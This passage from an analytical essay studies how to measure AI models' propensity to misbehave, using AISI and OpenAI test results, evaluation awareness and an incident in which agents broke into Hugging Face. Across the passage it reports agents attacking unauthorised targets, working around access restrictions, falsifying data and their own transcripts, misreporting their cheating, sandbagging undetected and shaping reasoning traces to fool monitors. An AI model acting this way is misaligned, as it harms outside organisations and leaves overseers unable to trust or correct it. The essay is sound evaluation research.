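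The rate depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports another set of AISI's figures. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 per cent, but chance cannot explain a fall that large. The gap between 12 and 29.2 per cent presumably reflects different scenarios or a different definition of an attack, and neither figure is the model's overall propensity to attack.

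A real incident also suggests that instructions matter. AISI reports that it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and found that some agents (models that take actions with software tools) had acted against real people and organisations outside those networks. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of these unsanctioned actions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI says AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause.

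Some of Astra's behaviour in the simulations is hard to interpret. It attacked more often than the other models, but it also often requested permission before attacking, which looks like restraint. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead. The two older models never requested permission.

### Why the tests rank the models differently

AISI found that Astra attacked more often than Sol, but most of the comparisons in OpenAI's system card favour Astra:

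| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised payment in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

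The second and fifth tests are the most puzzling pair, because both used hard cybersecurity tasks with a tempting way to break the rules. Training may explain some of the difference in results. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents attacked a real company in July 2026. It says it did not build training exercises to match the test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. What Astra learned from those penalties may have carried over to targets inside a test but not to software outside it.

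Ability may also explain some of the difference, because a model can complete an attack only if it is skilled enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol begins an attack in 20 per cent of runs and completes 30 per cent of those, while Astra begins one in 30 per cent and completes 95 per cent. Sol then completes attacks in 6 per cent of runs and Astra in 28.5 per cent, although Astra is only one and a half times as likely to begin one. GPT-5.5 may likewise have made no attacks because it was incapable of them. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra.

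Kehm wanted intelligence officers to state the circumstances whenever they described a capability. Evaluators need to do the same for propensity. Astra is better aligned than its predecessor in four rows of the table but not in the fifth. A company that plans to use the model for security work should care most about the second and fifth rows.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. If its true rate of harmful acts is *p* per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

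(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which permits up to 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses. A convenient approximation is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

OpenAI's largest test simulated its own staff's use of Astra. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both Sol and Astra produce that step again. A monitoring model then graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read workplace messages, though the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications.

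Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, and Sol received 73. Astra's rate is about 630 serious actions per million tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 430 to 880. Neither model received a grade 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, but by the formula above, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 55 per million tasks.

These limits assume that the runs are independent. If an evaluator runs ten scenarios 100 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs amount to only ten observations. The upper limit is then about 26 per cent.

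The figures are also accurate only if OpenAI's monitor caught every case. It judged misbehaviour largely from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less revealing than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious actions but only 42 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still make Astra's improvement look bigger than it was.

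Finally, the calculation assumes that the model meets the same conditions in tests and in use. AISI chose unusually tempting conditions, so its 29.2 per cent attack rate would greatly overstate the danger in ordinary work. If one real task in 10,000 resembled those scenarios, that rate would produce about 29 attacks per million tasks. The share of real tasks that resemble them is much harder to estimate than the attack rate in the simulation.

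### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that an AI system recognises it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the rate for Astra was 50.6 per cent. In OpenAI's simulation of staff use, which resembled real work more closely, the rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol.

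If a model behaves badly only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises half of the tests, its true rate of bad behaviour is twice the measured rate. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 standard runs, so the corrected figure would be 34 in 10,000, which is still low. But this correction assumes that the model mentions every test it recognises. If it recognised 99 per cent of the tests and mentioned only half, the true rate would be 100 times the measured rate, or 17 per cent. Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

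OpenAI tried to address this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That is good evidence that openly stated awareness did not produce the improvement, but it cannot rule out unstated awareness. OpenAI also showed another copy of Sol a real record and a simulated one and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to an older model.

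Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, its attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real software.

That excuse holds only if the model is right about what is real, since a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake can attack real systems by mistake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's system card also reports that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment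 as simulated before acting out of bounds.

A clean result from a model that may have recognised the test should barely change an evaluator's view of the model, because a well-behaved model and a deceptive one would both produce it. Evaluators could overcorrect by treating the result as evidence of deception, which would repeat the reasoning of the analysts who took the failure to find weapons in Iraq as a sign that they were hidden.

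### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices over six days. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

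The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Because of an error in the test, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as a correct answer without solving the task. They did not simply submit it, because they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

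The assumption was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. An evaluator who knew exactly what the agents could do would have known they might break into an outside company, but would have had little reason to expect this target. Predicting the target required knowing about the agents' mistake, just as predicting the missiles in Cuba required knowing how Khrushchev misjudged the United States.

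The evidence about motive is unusually rich, but it has flaws. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details, though METR said the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and these agents were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also found a way to falsify their own records. METR found altered passages, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

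The 700 attackers read one another's messages, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, so their actions are not independent evidence of what such agents tend to do. The incident is closer to a single observation for estimating how often this might happen again.

### Statements and reasoning as evidence

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to pursue a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. According to The Decoder, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

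A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of what it did, because a model that broke the rules can easily claim to have followed them. Suppose a model that followed the rules says so 98 per cent of the time, and one that broke them makes the same claim 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the claim should raise an evaluator's confidence that the model followed the rules from 80 per cent to only about 87 per cent.

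A reasoning trace is more like an intercepted message, because the model produces it while doing the task, not to answer an investigator. METR needed such traces to reconstruct the agents' motive. But intercepts are less useful when the sender can write them to suit a listener, and Astra is much better at this than earlier models. OpenAI instructed models on the form of their reasoning, for example to avoid certain words. Among traces of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When Astra was told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

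OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task in unrelated text. Complicated misconduct should therefore leave traces in a model's written reasoning, though simple misconduct may not. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may be less connected to its actions than an intercepted order usually is to what an army does next. In some of OpenAI's tests on health questions, researchers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning omitted the change and contained a justification that looked independent.

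### What release decisions rest on

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for what a model can do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity, Critical. OpenAI says it later concluded that Astra had reached it, after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It had to take such precautions because of what Astra could do, however well the model behaved.

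OpenAI based its decision to release Astra widely much more on the model's disposition. It acknowledged that its monitors had become less able to detect Astra's misbehaviour, but wrote that it was confident in releasing the model because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Before its own staff could use models of this class, OpenAI also required them to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

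That comparison is a weak basis for the decision. Sol was among the models in the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can be much better than Sol and still be unsafe. Astra can also do more damage when it misbehaves. By the logic of Singer's product, halving the number of serious incidents does not reduce the expected harm if each incident does twice the harm. However, OpenAI also blocked some uses and monitored every external use in which Astra operated software tools, so it did not rely on disposition alone.

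Anthropic also made a decision that depended on disposition when it introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its model Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. It argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment and continued observation. That seems right for behaviour that develops over long tasks, which nobody can test properly in a day, but some people will encounter the behaviour before the developer understands it.

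### Whether limits should follow capability

The case for basing limits on capability is close to the Army's old doctrine. Such limits do not require anyone to judge whether a model can be trusted. Evidence of propensity can easily mislead, because the behaviour changes with the wording of an instruction and may disappear when the model detects a test. It also has little bearing on misuse, because a criminal who steals a model or gets around its refusals supplies the hostile intent himself.

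However, capability tests depend on disposition more than this argument implies. An evaluator who concludes that a model cannot do something is assuming that it tried. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors built to detect this. Cheating causes the opposite error, since a model that has only exploited the test may appear to have solved the problem. A failure to find a dangerous ability is therefore not strong evidence that a model lacks it, though a genuine demonstration is strong evidence that the ability exists. This gave OpenAI good reason to act when it could not rule out a critical capability, before it had proof.

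Measuring propensity becomes important once a model has crossed the capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so that test gives no reason to trust one more than the other. If a developer releases such a model, the remaining risk depends on how often the model misbehaves and how often the safeguards fail. At Astra's rate in the simulation of staff use, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious actions. Safeguards that stopped 95 per cent of them would let through about 32, or about 315 if the true rate in use were ten times higher. Unless the developer refuses to release the model, it needs this kind of estimate, which it can't get from capability alone.

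How far to rely on propensity should depend on how much harm one failure could do. If a company can tolerate a coding agent that deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks, about 3,000 runs without a failure in realistic conditions would be enough evidence. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the tolerable rate might be one in a billion, and the company would need three billion such runs and a reason to believe that the model had not recognised them as tests. No current propensity test comes close to providing that evidence. For harms on this scale, limits should depend on capability, just as Rosato's pessimism about intentions is most reasonable where a mistake could destroy the state.

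### Rerunning and retraining a model

AISI changed the instructions in its test of Astra and ran the test 500 more times. Historians can't similarly rerun the early months of 1962 with a clear American warning to see whether Khrushchev would still have decided to send missiles to Cuba. What a state would do in a future crisis is usually a mystery, but what a model would do is closer to a secret if the evaluator can reproduce the situation.

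An analyst often cannot learn from tests how AI systems will behave. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of exchanges among hundreds of agents, which a test of one agent would not have reproduced. AISI based its simulation on incidents that had already happened, and said that finding new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question."

Developers also have far more complete records than any intelligence agency has. After four incidents, Anthropic scanned its test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found those four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models and may have missed some of the same things they did.

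According to The Decoder, METR thinks future inquiries should also ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. Investigators with access to the model and its training records can test all three by experiment, while the commissions that studied Israel's failures could only question witnesses and read files.

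A developer can also retrain a model that behaves badly, which no government can do to a foreign leader. But a propensity measured before retraining may not hold afterward, much as an estimate of Iran's intentions lost much of its value when Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father. If the developer trains the model on situations that resemble a test, a better score may show only that the model has learned the test.

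The best protection against this is to test for things that were not part of training. OpenAI built two of its tests after it finished training Astra. In one, a second model refused to let Astra carry out an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the other, Astra encountered warnings and access restrictions during office work and tried to work around them in 19 per cent of runs.
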